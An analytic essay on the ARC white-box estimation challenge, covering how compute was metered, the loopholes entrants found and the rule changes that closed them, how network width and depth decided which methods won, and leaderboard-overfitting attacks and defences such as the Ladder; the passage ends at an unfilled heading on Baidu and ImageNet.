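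The charge affected which algorithm used the least counted compute. amalgonim compared two ways of reducing the counted compute of each layer. Grouping inputs let the program skip many multiplications by zero, and with 16 groups it reduced the count by a factor of 1.18. Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer multiplications and more additions, reduced it by a factor of 1.11. Using both reduced it by a factor of only 1.02, because Strassen's method adds 28 calls for each multiplication it replaces, and the grouping had split each layer into many small multiplications.

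skye_nygaard nearly made an expensive mistake by looking only at the operation count. A rewritten version of the program saved 524 million counted operations per network and produced identical output. It also spent about 2.2 more seconds outside the counter, which cost more than 400 times as much as it saved.

### Prices that favoured samplers

When Phase 1 opened on 18 June 2026, a multiplication counted as the same amount of compute for every type of number. Copying, rearranging and looking up values did not count. AIcrowd's *Flopscope v0.8.0 Release Candidate Available!* stated the principle that computing on values counted toward an entrant's compute use but moving them did not.

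Entrants soon found ways to get two results from an operation counted as one. A complex number has two parts, and multiplying a + bi by an ordinary weight w gives aw + bwi. If a program stores one sample in each part, it can multiply both by the weight, and this counts as one multiplication. jamespayor reported this in a reply to the announcement. Another entrant then said that their two most recent submissions were just accounting tricks, with a true score of around 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. A third complained that it was impossible to tell real scores from those achieved by number packing.

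Programs could also pack two 32-bit numbers into one 64-bit number, or calculate a large table once and then look up results without adding to their compute count. According to the Phase 1 update, many submissions exploited these gaps. AIcrowd revised the amounts of compute it counted for operations on 24 July, about two thirds of the way through the round.

| Operation | Price at opening | Price from 24 July |
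|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 32-bit numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply two 64-bit numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Multiply two complex numbers with 32-bit parts | 1 | 6 |
| Copy or join arrays, per element | 0 | 1 |
| Look up or sort values, per element | 0 | 4 |

AIcrowd then regraded the affected entries. Entry #314695, a mechanistic method based on cumulant propagation, had used NumPy's default 64-bit numbers. According to the correction to its *Phase 1 write-up*, its multiplier rose from 0.169 to 0.300, which raised its score from 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.77 × 10⁻⁶ even though the method and its raw error of 5.89 × 10⁻⁶ had not changed. The write-up estimates that switching to 32-bit numbers would have brought the score back to about 0.9 × 10⁻⁶.

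The entrant chose not to resubmit #314695, because the write-up's claim was about the mechanism, not the rank. The entrant did convert a separate sampling entry to 32-bit numbers, and that entry's score improved slightly, from 3.17 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.07 × 10⁻⁷, while its raw error stayed the same.

Undercounting the compute used by some operations helped samplers far more than the low-compute mechanistic methods the organisers hoped to see. On the sampling plateau, any trick that halves the compute counted for a run also halves the score, while a mechanistic method already at the floor gains nothing from a lower count. The mechanistic entry #314331 was at this floor and kept its score of 2.45 × 10⁻⁶ through the regrade.

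Some gaps in the compute count were bugs. According to AIcrowd's changelog, an early version of flopscope failed to count random-number generation when a program used certain standard generators, so a sampler could draw its inputs without adding to its compute count. The participant williawa reported that flopscope undercounted the compute for solving batches of linear equations, and jtel found that it could assign a negative count to operations on empty arrays. AIcrowd fixed these bugs and credited both participants.

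Other gaps are harder to fix. thylinao showed that a program can pack 32 true-or-false values into one 32-bit number, so that an operation on all of them counts only once. A 64-bit number holds twice as many values, but operations on it count double, so the saving stops at a factor of 32. The organisers reproduced the result but left the counting rule unchanged, because the meter can't distinguish packed values from an ordinary whole number. They allowed the technique but said that the Alignment Research Center might adjust, re-evaluate or disqualify an entry that used it mainly to get a larger sampling budget. Applying that condition requires a person to judge the purpose of a calculation, even though the contest ranks entries by formula.

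The new rules for counting compute also discouraged some legitimate methods. About half of the values in these networks are zero after each ReLU, so a program could in principle skip about half of the multiplications. It would have to look up the weights for the non-zero values, however, and amalgonim calculated that each look-up counts as twice as much compute as the arithmetic it supports. Skipping zeros is therefore worthwhile only for neurons that are active on fewer than a third of the inputs.

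### Better scores from cheaper arithmetic

Even if the rules count the compute for every operation correctly, an entrant can improve the score without improving the estimate. The usual way to multiply two matrices splits each into four blocks and computes eight block products. Strassen's method, which Winograd later refined, gets the same answer from seven products and some extra additions. Repeating the method within each block product compounds the saving. With five levels, a program needs 7⁵ = 16,807 small products instead of 8⁵ = 32,768.

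skye_nygaard tested this on 100 networks with the input design unchanged.

| Method of multiplication | Raw error | Share of budget | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.283 × 10⁻⁷ | 98.9% | 2.26 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Strassen–Winograd | 2.282 × 10⁻⁷ | 64.3% | 1.46 × 10⁻⁷ |

A well-known method of multiplying matrices improved the entry's score by a factor of 1.54 at virtually the same raw error. The entry's main statistical idea, replacing a randomised sampling scheme with the geometric design, had improved the score by a factor of 1.53. The scoring rule therefore rewarded the faster arithmetic about as much as the statistical idea.

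pranay212's last few changes were of the same kind. They avoided unnecessary products and intermediate arrays, improving the score by 7.5% from the first 56,000-pair version with no reported change in raw error.

Savings like these do reduce the amount of arithmetic, and a mechanistic method that spends more than 10% of its budget on matrix multiplication could use them too. However, they do not help anyone understand how a network's weights determine its behaviour. They also do not always make a program faster. As amalgonim notes, entrants are rewarded for reducing metered compute, not running time.

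Flopscope counts the same compute for 16-bit and 32-bit operations, although their running times can differ greatly. Many modern chips process 16-bit numbers faster, but in amalgonim's test, a 16-bit matrix multiplication took 16 times as long as a 32-bit one on the team's machine. The extra time did not count against the compute limit because it was spent inside flopscope.

### Computing outside the counter

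The exchange rate for outside time was very favourable for compiled code, although AIcrowd described it as unfavourable, meaning that entrants should do better by using flopscope. According to thylinao, one modern processor core can perform 1.5 to 2 × 10¹¹ operations per second on 32-bit matrix multiplication, while a second of outside time counted as only 10¹¹ FLOPs. Entrants' programs also initially had access to 16 virtual processors, equivalent to eight physical cores, so a program that kept all eight busy could perform 12 to 16 operations for each one counted.

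Some participants did this by bundling their own compiled numerical libraries, which the rules allowed. The organisers reported that these entrants were in effect running efficient Monte Carlo sampling where the meter could not count it. The organisers also checked a random sample of submissions and found that the vast majority did not do this. At the end of July or in early August, with version 0.10 of flopscope, AIcrowd limited entrants' own code to one physical core.

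thylinao estimated that this change moved the top of the leaderboard by a factor of about six, but found that some entries were still using the gap. Their counted operations came to between 2 and 13 million per network, enough for at most three runs of the network, while their total charge was above 2.3 × 10¹¹. Almost all of their computation was happening outside the counter, at what thylinao estimated was still about half the proper price.

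Timing also made scores less repeatable. *Recommendation*, a participant's proposal for changing the rule, reported that identical files received quite different scores depending on how busy the grading machines were. The participant considered raising λ but pointed out that no single rate could be right, since the amount of computation done in a second can differ by a factor of about 100 between types of operation. The participant also suggested either limiting outside time or banning outside computation and scoring only counted operations.

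### The Phase 2 rules

Phase 2 combined the ban with a time limit. AIcrowd required entrants to do all computation through flopscope and reduced the formula to C = F. The rules prohibited compiled code, bundled numerical libraries and parallel threads. They also prohibited computing anything while flopscope was running an operation. Without that last rule, a program could have done uncounted computation during those operations, because outside time excluded the time flopscope spent on its own calculations.

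Programs still need ordinary Python to run loops and choose the next operation. Phase 2 allowed 0.4 seconds of this per network without counting it toward the compute limit, and an entry that took longer received zeros for that network. The organisers called this allowance "plumbing" and said they could disqualify an entry that did meaningful computation within it. Automated checks covered every submission, and AI agents, then people, reviewed the cases that remained doubtful.

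The new rule replaced a discount on outside time with a hard limit, which changed the best way to organise a program. In Phase 1, an extra 0.3 seconds of calls used 11% of the budget. In Phase 2, the same calls did not affect the score if the total stayed below 0.4 seconds, and ruined it otherwise. Before the organisers chose the limit, amalgonim had warned that a limit would restrict the number of calls more than the amount of arithmetic. On the team's machine, splitting 32 large matrix multiplications into 512 smaller ones added about 0.3 seconds, three quarters of the limit later chosen.

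Neither phase counted compute used before submission. Entrants could bundle lookup tables, fitted constants and other precomputed data, and loading them was not counted either. This favours methods that move work from the scored run to an earlier stage. Team Puffi's mechanistic entry, for instance, used coefficients fitted on 160 public networks. In Phase 2, the organisers reserved the right to reject any file they did not consider genuine data.

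### Whether counting was worth the trouble

The Alignment Research Center wanted entrants to work on algorithms rather than optimise code for a particular processor. Counting operations served that aim reasonably well once outside computation was banned. A student with a laptop could develop an entry under the same rules as a company with a cluster, and an organiser could regrade it on a different machine and get the same operation count.

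Counting compute gave the organisers substantial extra work alongside running the contest. During the warm-up round, a preliminary check used a budget of 10¹⁰ FLOPs instead of the real 6.8 × 10¹⁰ and wrongly rejected some entries, as AIcrowd acknowledged in the feedback thread. Later in the round, a change to how the software classified time altered every score, so the organisers had to regrade everything. In Phase 1, they changed prices and hardware while entrants were still optimising for the old ones. They also extended the deadline to 10 August.

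The organizers' policy on loopholes was sensible. AIcrowd said in the Phase 1 update that finding a gap in the compute-counting rules would not by itself disqualify anyone, and that it would correct the rules and rerun all affected entries. It also offered community prizes of $500 to $5,000 for useful feedback. This gave participants a reason to report mistakes, and several did. But the Alignment Research Center had warned at the outset that a program could deliberately alter the meter's counts in memory, and that this would clearly be hacking.

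The counter itself seems to have been working properly by the end of Phase 1. According to the census update, the entrant qi_zhang5 audited version 0.10 and found that equivalent ways of multiplying matrices all received the same count. The audit concerned counted operations, so it does not contradict thylinao's finding about outside time.

### Limits in other competitions

Organisers can avoid most of this accounting by running every entry on the same machine for a fixed time. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest to train the best small language model in ten minutes on eight H100 graphics processors. The model's weights and training code together had to fit into 16 megabytes. Nobody had to decide how much a 64-bit multiplication should count, but under a time limit, faster code allows more training. The size limit also restricted how much entrants could prepare in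 advance, whereas the white-box challenge left preparation almost unrestricted.

AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long training algorithms take to reach a target performance on standard hardware. An algorithm that misses the target on one task gets an infinite time for that task. This penalty does less damage than a prediction of zeros because the final score depends on how often an algorithm comes close to the fastest time, not on an average of the times. An algorithm that fails one task therefore loses only the credit for that task. The white-box challenge could have limited the damage in a similar way while keeping its hard budget.

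The 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition asked entrants to remove the influence of selected training examples from a model. Retraining from scratch without those examples does this perfectly but takes a lot of compute. To rule it out, the organisers rejected programs that took longer than a set fraction of the retraining time. Programs that beat the limit earned nothing extra for running faster. A cut-off like this suits tasks that have a well-known but slow solution.

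Entrants in ARC Prize 2025 had to work within the computing limits of Kaggle, the platform that hosted it. The winning team, NVARC, reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. The report *ARC Prize 2025* attributes this result to large amounts of synthetic training data and to test-time training, in which a model trains further on the examples in each new puzzle before answering. The third-placed team also used test-time training and combined answers from several altered versions of each puzzle. The runner-up built a model that was specialised for two-dimensional grids and repeatedly revised its own answers.

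Synthetic data generation and test-time training both suit a limit on the cost of each answer. Generating the data can be expensive, but entrants finish it before the scored run begins, so it doesn't count toward the limit. Test-time training then uses the small budget for each answer to train the model on that puzzle.

Systems outside the contest could reach higher accuracy by spending more. In its results announcement, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle, and a system that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers at 54% for about $30. The second system scored more than twice as high as NVARC, at about 150 times the cost. The comparison is inexact because the organisers used a separate set of puzzles for commercial systems. Still, the scores suggest that the spending limit affected which kind of system could win, since both commercial systems cost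 more than the contest's $0.20 per puzzle.

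## How the choice of test problem decides which method wins

The organisers of the white-box challenge changed the width and depth of the test networks between rounds but kept the task and the basic scoring formula. A different kind of method took the lead after each change.

In the warm-up round, the best entries appeared to be versions of the organisers' own third-order cumulant propagation, combined with trained networks that took its estimates as inputs. For Phase 1, the organisers made the test networks four times deeper, because their existing algorithms did poorly on deep networks. They expected this to reward entrants who took the mechanistic analysis further, but sampling methods dominated instead. For Phase 2, they made the test networks four times wider and half as deep, which AIcrowd said was meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. By September, one such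 entry was beating plain sampling by a factor of more than 200.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width × depth | 256 × 8 | 256 × 32 | 1,024 × 16 |
| Budget in FLOPs | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Budget in runs of the network | 65,000 | 65,000 | 65,500 |
| Adjusted score of plain sampling | about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Adjusted score of covariance propagation | about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.62 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.93 × 10⁻⁷ |

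The figures in the third row include only matrix multiplications. They show that the organisers raised the budget in proportion to the compute needed to run the network, so a plain sampler could always run it about the same number of times.

Covariance propagation, in the last row, is a useful reference point because it came with the starter kit and entrants could submit it unchanged. It scored about 1.4 times worse than plain sampling in the warm-up round, ten times worse in Phase 1 and three times better in Phase 2.

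### Who led each phase

The public leaderboards show large gaps between kinds of method, but their scores are provisional. AIcrowd awards the score prizes after rerunning one chosen entry per team on new networks. The winners were due to be announced on 15 November 2026. AIcrowd also plans a report with the final leaderboard and a taxonomy of the methods.

The published Phase 1 write-ups support the organisers' view that sampling did best. *A technique census of Phase 1* covers five entries that scored between 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, and all five ran the network on very evenly spread inputs. But the write-ups are a selective sample. One participant scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the participant's own, nearly all of which were undocumented. The leader on the final public board, ednacob, scored 1.85 × 10⁻⁸, about five times better than the best of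 the five entries in the census.

Team Puffi submitted both a mechanistic entry and a sampling entry, and the mechanistic one scored 18 times worse (*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*). Comparing two entries from the same team removes some of the effect of differences in skill between teams.

### Why width helps cumulant propagation

The normal approximation behind cumulant propagation improves with width, and a short calculation shows how quickly.

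If the n outputs hⱼ of the previous layer are independent and have weights wⱼ, the cumulant of order k of their weighted sum is

κₖ(Σ wⱼhⱼ) = Σ wⱼᵏ κₖ(hⱼ)

The weights have a typical size of about 1/√n. The fourth-order sum therefore has n terms of size 1/n², and since wⱼ⁴ is never negative, they add up to about 1/n. The third-order terms are larger, about 1/n^1.5, but their signs are random, so they mostly cancel. Their sum is only about √n times the size of one term, which is again 1/n. Neurons beyond the first layer are not quite independent, so this argument is only a sketch.

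Covariance propagation ignores these cumulants, so its error in each mean is about 1/n and its squared error about 1/n², the rate Wu and colleagues give for K = 2. At third order, the rate is 1/n³. Going from 256 to 1,024 neurons should therefore cut the squared error by a factor of 16 for covariance propagation and 64 for the third-order method, while a sampler gets no such benefit from the extra width.

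The yardstick program's results fit this prediction reasonably well. At width 256, its raw error was about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 8 layers and 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ with 32, so with 16 layers it would probably have been in between. In Phase 2, with 16 layers and width 1,024, the raw error was 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, so the extra width reduced it by a factor of between 9 and 17.

Width also makes cumulant propagation more expensive. The full third-order algorithm of Wu and colleagues takes about 30n³L² FLOPs, where L is the number of layers. One run of the network takes about 2n²L, and the budget covers about 65,000 runs, so the algorithm needs a share of the budget equal to

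30n³L² / (65,000 × 2n²L) ≈ nL/4,400

The third-order method needs about half the compute budget in the warm-up round, 1.9 times the budget in Phase 1 and 3.7 times the budget in Phase 2. The organisers tied the budget to the compute needed for one run, so samplers could do the same number of runs in every round, while the third-order method became harder to fit within the budget. The accuracy advantage of cumulant methods in Phase 2 therefore helped only entrants who could find a version that used much less compute.

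### Why depth hurts it

The weight variance that keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer also keeps errors at a steady size. According to the census, hyojun_kwon measured how an error in one layer's means affects the next layer and found that it passes through at almost exactly its original size. Each layer also adds its own approximation error, and later layers don't shrink the total.

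The third-order method loses the most accuracy as depth increases. hyojun_kwon found that its error grew by a factor of 3.1 from 4 layers to 8, 7.9 from 8 to 16, and 11.8 from 16 to 32. Its error therefore grew by a factor of about 93 from 8 layers to 32, whereas the error of covariance propagation grew by a factor of only 1.8 between the warm-up round and Phase 1. The extra depth removed most of the benefit of tracking third-order statistics. Another participant, pscamillo, matched full third-order propagation in Phase 1 with 1/500 of the compute by multiplying a second-order method's estimates by 0.9921.

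Sampling, by contrast, gets easier with depth. The average squared output of these networks stays close to 1, and predicting zero for every neuron in the warm-up round gave an error of 0.83, so the variance V of a single run was about 0.17. With 32 layers, V was 0.0405. As random layers accumulate, the network's outputs for different inputs become more alike, so each run is a better guide to the average. Phase 1 therefore made the problem about four times easier for samplers but harder for cumulant methods.

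The organisers were partly right that deeper networks would encourage the kind of analysis they wanted. Team Puffi developed a new mechanistic method for Phase 1. Instead of storing fourth-order statistics, it rebuilds an approximation to them at each layer from at most four patterns in the covariances. According to the census, this cut the error on 32-layer networks by 77% compared with the third-order method and by 48% compared with the fourth-order one, using about 1/200 of the fourth-order method's compute. The error also grew more slowly with depth, roughly as L²·²¹ instead of L²·⁶⁹. But it was still 7.9 times the error of a good sampler on the same networks, and the score ranked Team Puffi's method below methods the organisers found less interesting.

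### Where sampling overtakes the analytic baseline

In Phase 2, the organisers changed width and depth at the same time, so comparing rounds cannot separate their effects. A participant, jamesrahenry, separated them by testing every combination of five widths and seven depths. Plain sampling got the same compute as an uncorrected analytic baseline, enough for 2n runs at width n. jamesrahenry compared the two methods' median errors and reported the depth at which sampling overtook the baseline.

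| Width | Depth at which sampling overtakes |
|---|---|
| 64 | below 24 |
| 128 | 24 |
| 256 | 32 |
| 512 | 32 to 48 |
| 1,024 | 48 or more |

Depth and width both mattered, and at 12 layers the baseline won at every width. Phase 1's networks were almost exactly at the crossover point, where the two methods have equal error. The ratio of their errors was 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.38. Phase 2's networks, at 16 layers and width 1,024, were well within the range where the analytic method wins.

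Doubling the width from 128 to 256 raised the crossover only from 24 layers to 32, so an organiser could not keep the contest balanced by scaling width and depth in proportion.

Under the contest's scoring rule, the analytic baseline scored much worse than sampling even when the two were equally accurate at equal compute. At width 256, the baseline used as much compute as 512 runs, less than 1% of the budget. With the floor at 10%, a sampler could make about 6,500 runs for the same multiplier. This nearly 13-fold difference accounts for the tenfold gap in the Phase 1 scores. At width 1,024, the baseline used as much compute as 2,048 runs, which reduced the sampler's advantage from the floor to a factor of 3.2. Wider networks therefore helped the analytic method both by making it more accurate and by reducing the share of its compute saving that was lost to the floor.

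The exact depth at which sampling starts to beat the analytic method depends on which version of each is used. Sampling with evenly spread inputs would win at shallower depths. Fitted corrections to the analytic method would move the crossover deeper, since they lower its error by a factor of 5 to 10 according to the census.

### Making third-order statistics affordable

504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes how a one-person team got third-order cumulant propagation to fit within the Phase 2 budget. The entry ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard in September, five weeks before the round closed.

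| Version | Raw error | Share of budget | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation from the starter kit | 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4% | 3.93 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Third-order statistics, with reorganised algebra | 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ | 49.9% | 2.22 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Approximate fourth-order statistics | 2.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 49.2% | 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ |
| More feedback between statistics, less work at the last layer | 2.08 × 10⁻⁸ | 47.8% | 9.95 × 10⁻⁹ |
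| Compression of older contributions | 2.15 × 10⁻⁸ | 36.7% | 7.90 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Constants adapted to each network | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 36.7% | 7.80 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Faster matrix multiplication and less overhead | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 25.3% | 5.40 × 10⁻⁹ |

A full table of third-order cumulants for 1,024 neurons has more than a billion entries. Wu and colleagues avoid storing it by treating it as a sum of "sources". Each ReLU layer makes the distribution a little less normal, and the program stores that contribution as one source, made up of a few matrices. It then updates those matrices by multiplying them by the weights of every later layer. There are 15 sources by the end of a 16-layer network, and because the program updates all existing sources at every layer, the amount of computation grows with the square of the depth.

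The next ReLU uses only two parts of the billion-entry table: the skewness of each neuron (1,024 numbers) and a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of third-order statistics for pairs of neurons. 504aldo started from a version of the organisers' code that kept only some of the full algorithm's terms, and rearranged the algebra to compute those two parts with fewer multiplications.

The budget allows 1,024 multiplications of one 1,024 × 1,024 matrix by another. The number of live sources rises from 1 to 15 through the network, so the program makes 120 source updates in total. At about seven multiplications per update, this takes about 840 multiplications, or 82% of the budget. The rearranged version uses four per update, for a total of 480, or 47%. Including everything else the program does, the measured totals were 83% and 50%, and the two versions gave the same answers apart from rounding.

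504aldo's raw error of 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ is roughly what the earlier results would predict. Judging by Team Puffi's comparison, the third-order method's error on Phase 1's networks was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing that by 64 for the extra width and by 6.5 for half the depth gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁸. 504aldo's version, which left out some terms, had about one and a half times that error.

Computing fourth-order statistics by the standard route would have taken at least 95% of the budget. 504aldo found that the part that mattered, apart from its diagonal, was nearly proportional to the covariances, with one constant of proportionality for each layer. Using this shortcut nearly halved the error without taking more of the budget. Another team tested the relationship in its own program and found that it almost vanished in deep layers, but 504aldo replied that the team had measured a different fourth-order quantity.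 Nobody has explained why the shortcut works. The better evidence that it does is the final error in 504aldo's own tests, which was 4.20 × 10⁻⁸ without fourth-order statistics, 2.23 × 10⁻⁸ with the shortcut and 2.04 × 10⁻⁸ with the full calculation.

The compression step relies on a source becoming simpler as it passes through more layers. The program describes a source with 1,024 directions at first, 384 once it is more than four layers old, and 224 after seven layers. Using 256 directions instead of 384 raised the error by 22%. The organisers had been exploring a related idea. According to AIcrowd's summary of the town hall, they said that activity in deep layers concentrates in fewer directions and that a program could devote more of its compute to those.

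The score improved by a factor of 73 from the starter kit's program to the last version. Better statistics and compression accounted for a factor of 50. The rest came from Strassen's method and related engineering, which left the raw error unchanged.

Sampling could barely improve 504aldo's estimate because it was already so accurate. The blend in *Complementary errors beat either branch* worked because its two estimates had errors of similar size. A plain sampler using 10% of the budget has a squared error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, more than 500 times that of 504aldo's estimate, so the best possible blend would lower the error by about 0.2%. 504aldo also tried using the analytic method as a control variate for a sampler. The control variate needed to cut the sampler's variance by a factor of at least 33, but the best version cut it by a factor of 1.5.

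The entries at the top of the board were better still. On 10 September, the leader, marius_binner, had a raw error of 1.71 × 10⁻⁸ using 15.8% of the budget, for a score of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. 504aldo did not know how the top entries worked and guessed that they did not track separate sources at all. A plain sampler with the leader's share of the budget would have an error more than 400 times larger, so the top entries were probably not conventional samplers, but this does not show that they used cumulants.

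### Other explanations for the reversal

Besides changing the network's shape, Phase 2 banned computation outside the counter. The ban removed an advantage that had mostly helped samplers, worth a factor of about six by thylinao's estimate. Team Puffi's sampling entry beat plain sampling by a factor of seven. A Phase 2 sampler with both advantages in full would have scored about 2.9 × 10⁻⁸, still five times worse than 504aldo. A Phase 2 entry that beat plain sampling by a factor of 35, as ednacob did in Phase 1, would have scored 3.4 × 10⁻⁸.

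AIcrowd also cut the number of submissions from 50 per team per day to 10. The cut probably mattered less, since entrants could test their programs on public networks at home, and 504aldo tuned most constants on just eight of them. A new memory limit of 8 GB put cumulant methods at a disadvantage because they store many large matrices. 504aldo's program used up to 5.5 GB.

The effect of what teams learned from Phase 1 is harder to assess. Most of the successful ideas in the write-ups concerned sampling, so copying them should have helped samplers. However, the organisers had published their cumulant code in May, as Hilton announced, and AIcrowd said in its Phase 2 announcement which kind of method the new networks were meant to suit. Some teams may have switched to cumulants for these reasons alone, and we cannot tell from the leaderboard how much more the samplers would have improved if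 those teams had kept working on them.

The number of high-ranking cumulant entries is a poor measure of the method's strength because entrants shared code. After 504aldo released the program, a participant counted 13 exact copies under other names. But sharing does not explain the reversal, because about 20 teams had already done better than 504aldo's first third-order version, submitted before the release. That version ranked 22nd of 92 with a score of 2.22 × 10⁻⁸.

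None of these changes explains the yardstick program's results. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports the program's scores in both phases. It went from ten times worse than plain sampling in Phase 1 to three times better in Phase 2, although it gained nothing from its authors' experience or the rules on outside computation. The new shape and the floor together improved covariance propagation's score by a factor of about 30 before any entrant had written code. They should have helped third-order methods more, whose errors fall faster with width and rise faster with depth.

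The organisers chose the Phase 2 shape after seeing the Phase 1 results, in order to help cumulant methods. The success of those methods in Phase 2 is therefore good evidence for the theory of how width and depth affect them, but weak evidence that mechanistic methods beat sampling in general. Samplers would probably have led again on a third shape, such as 256 × 64.

### Tuning to one shape

Since every test network in a round has the same shape, entrants can also tune a method to that shape. 504aldo rebuilt one of Team Puffi's Phase 1 approximations for Phase 2. According to the census, the original had about half the error of third-order propagation after nine layers of a Phase 1 network. On Phase 2's networks, 504aldo's reconstruction had a raw error of 9.8 × 10⁻⁷, about 22 times that of the first third-order version in the table. Team Puffi might have adapted it better, but fitting 144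 new constants improved the result by only 7%.

504aldo's own entry has similar limits. Its constant of proportionality for each layer comes from networks of exactly the Phase 2 shape, as do the ages and numbers of directions it uses for compression. The program switches to a simpler method for any other shape, which it had to handle because AIcrowd's preliminary check used some networks with 32 layers.

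The private re-evaluation catches programs that have memorised particular networks, but constants tuned to 1,024 × 16 will work just as well on new networks of that shape. To find out whether a method works across depths, the organisers would have to score it at several, including some entrants had not seen. Scoring a single depth keeps the problem well defined, but the ranking then applies only to that depth and width, and in this contest choosing a different shape reversed the ranking.

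## Repeated submissions, hidden tests and leaderboard exploits

An entrant can also tune a method to the test cases behind a leaderboard without seeing the answers, because each reported score reveals a little about them. Suppose a contest asks for 10,000 yes-or-no labels and reports the percentage correct. An entrant who changes one answer and resubmits learns that label from whether the score rises or falls by 0.01 percentage points. After 400 such submissions, the entrant knows roughly 400 labels and can guess the rest, scoring 52% on the leaderboard but still only 50% on new cases.

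When people reuse a test set while adjusting their entries, their scores on it become too optimistic, a problem called adaptive overfitting. Kaggle usually guards against this by dividing the test cases into two parts. Scores on one part appear on the public leaderboard during the contest, and scores on the other decide the prizes. Overfitting to the public part therefore doesn't win prizes, but the public leaderboard can still mislead entrants and anyone who cites it.

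### The boosting attack

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses submissions far more efficiently. The entrant submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and chooses each label by majority vote among them. The attack gets stronger if the entrant also keeps the guesses that score below 50% and flips their answers, which turns a score of 49.5% into 50.5%.

With 10,000 labels, a random guess scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. After the flips, the average is 50.4%, because a normal variable lies on average 0.8 standard deviations from its mean. On any one label, about 201.6 of 400 votes are therefore correct, compared with 200 by pure chance. The number of correct votes has a standard deviation of 10, so the lead of 1.6 votes is 0.16 standard deviations, and the majority is right with probability Φ(0.16), or about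 56%. For k guesses and n labels, the formula is

public accuracy ≈ Φ(0.8 × √(k/n))

| Use of 400 submissions | Score on the public labels | Score on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best random guess | 51.5% | 50% |
| Test one label at a time | 52.0% | 50% |
| Majority vote, dropping guesses below half | 54.5% | 50% |
| Majority vote, flipping guesses below half | 56.3% | 50% |

Rounding the scores is a weak defence. The entrant only needs to know whether each guess scores above or below 50%, and Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works whenever scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is one percentage point here. Kaggle's rounding was much finer, at five decimal places. Some scoring formulas reveal much more per submission. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes deducing the test labels from reported scores, which earned a perfect score and fourth place out of 848 in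 the first stage of a Kaggle contest.

Submission limits slow the attack, but they have to be strict. The white-box challenge's Phase 1 limit of 50 a day would have allowed 400 guesses in eight days.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is an algorithm called the Ladder, which shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a certain margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so the team cannot tell a slightly better submission from a much worse one.

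In the version meant for real contests, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. For random guesses at 10,000 labels, this is 0.7 percentage points. If the first guess scores 50%, the next score shown must be above 50.7%, and the one after that above 51.4%. Only about one random guess in 430 scores above 51.4%. An attacker who submits 400 guesses will typically see two or three different scores, and the leaderboard score will end up about one percentage point too high instead of six.

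After k submissions scored on n test cases, the Ladder's worst-case error is on the order of (log k/n)^(1/3), while the attack makes an ordinary leaderboard wrong by about √(k/n). Extra submissions add very little to the Ladder's error. But this guarantee assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

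The Ladder's drawback is that it hides small but real improvements from entrants. Blum and Hardt checked how much this mattered by replaying 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The order of the top ten differed only slightly from Kaggle's own ranking, and the differences were not statistically significant. But that contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the replay shows only that the Ladder did no harm. The evidence that it helps comes from simulated attacks.

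### Little overfitting on Kaggle

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), looked for adaptive overfitting in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They compared every submission's public score with its private one. If entrants had been tuning their models to the public test cases, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stopped improving.

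In most contests, public and private scores rose together. Among the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap between the two was usually within two percentage points, and was negative about as often as positive. Roelofs and colleagues attribute the larger gaps in five contests to very small test sets or to public and private cases that came from different distributions. In one contest, all the test data came from seven people.

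The best submissions had the most opportunity to overfit, so the researchers also examined the top 10% separately. In one contest with over 24,000 submissions, this group's public scores were about one point better than its private scores. The researchers suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

These results are compatible with the attack, which needs many submissions per team. The photo contest had about nine per team and 3,600 public examples. With those numbers and binary labels, even the boosting attack gains only 1.6 points.

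Ordinary entrants also submit variants of a working model, which mostly make the same mistakes. Suppose a team submits 100 equally good variants to a test with 10,000 cases, and for any two variants, one is right and the other wrong on 2% of cases. Luck will make the best variant look about a quarter of a percentage point better than it is. The attack would gain more than three points from the same number of submissions. Blum and Hardt add that an analyst who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one is in effect following the Ladder voluntarily.

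Incentives probably also discourage overfitting, because Kaggle awards prizes on private scores and an entrant who overfits the public cases gains only a temporary rank. The study therefore gives good evidence about contests with hidden final tests, and weaker evidence about leaderboards where the public score determines the reward. Its method cannot detect cheating that raises public and private scores equally. It also does not establish whether the same holds for regression contests, such as the white-box challenge, where entrants predict quantities.

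### Baidu and ImageNet

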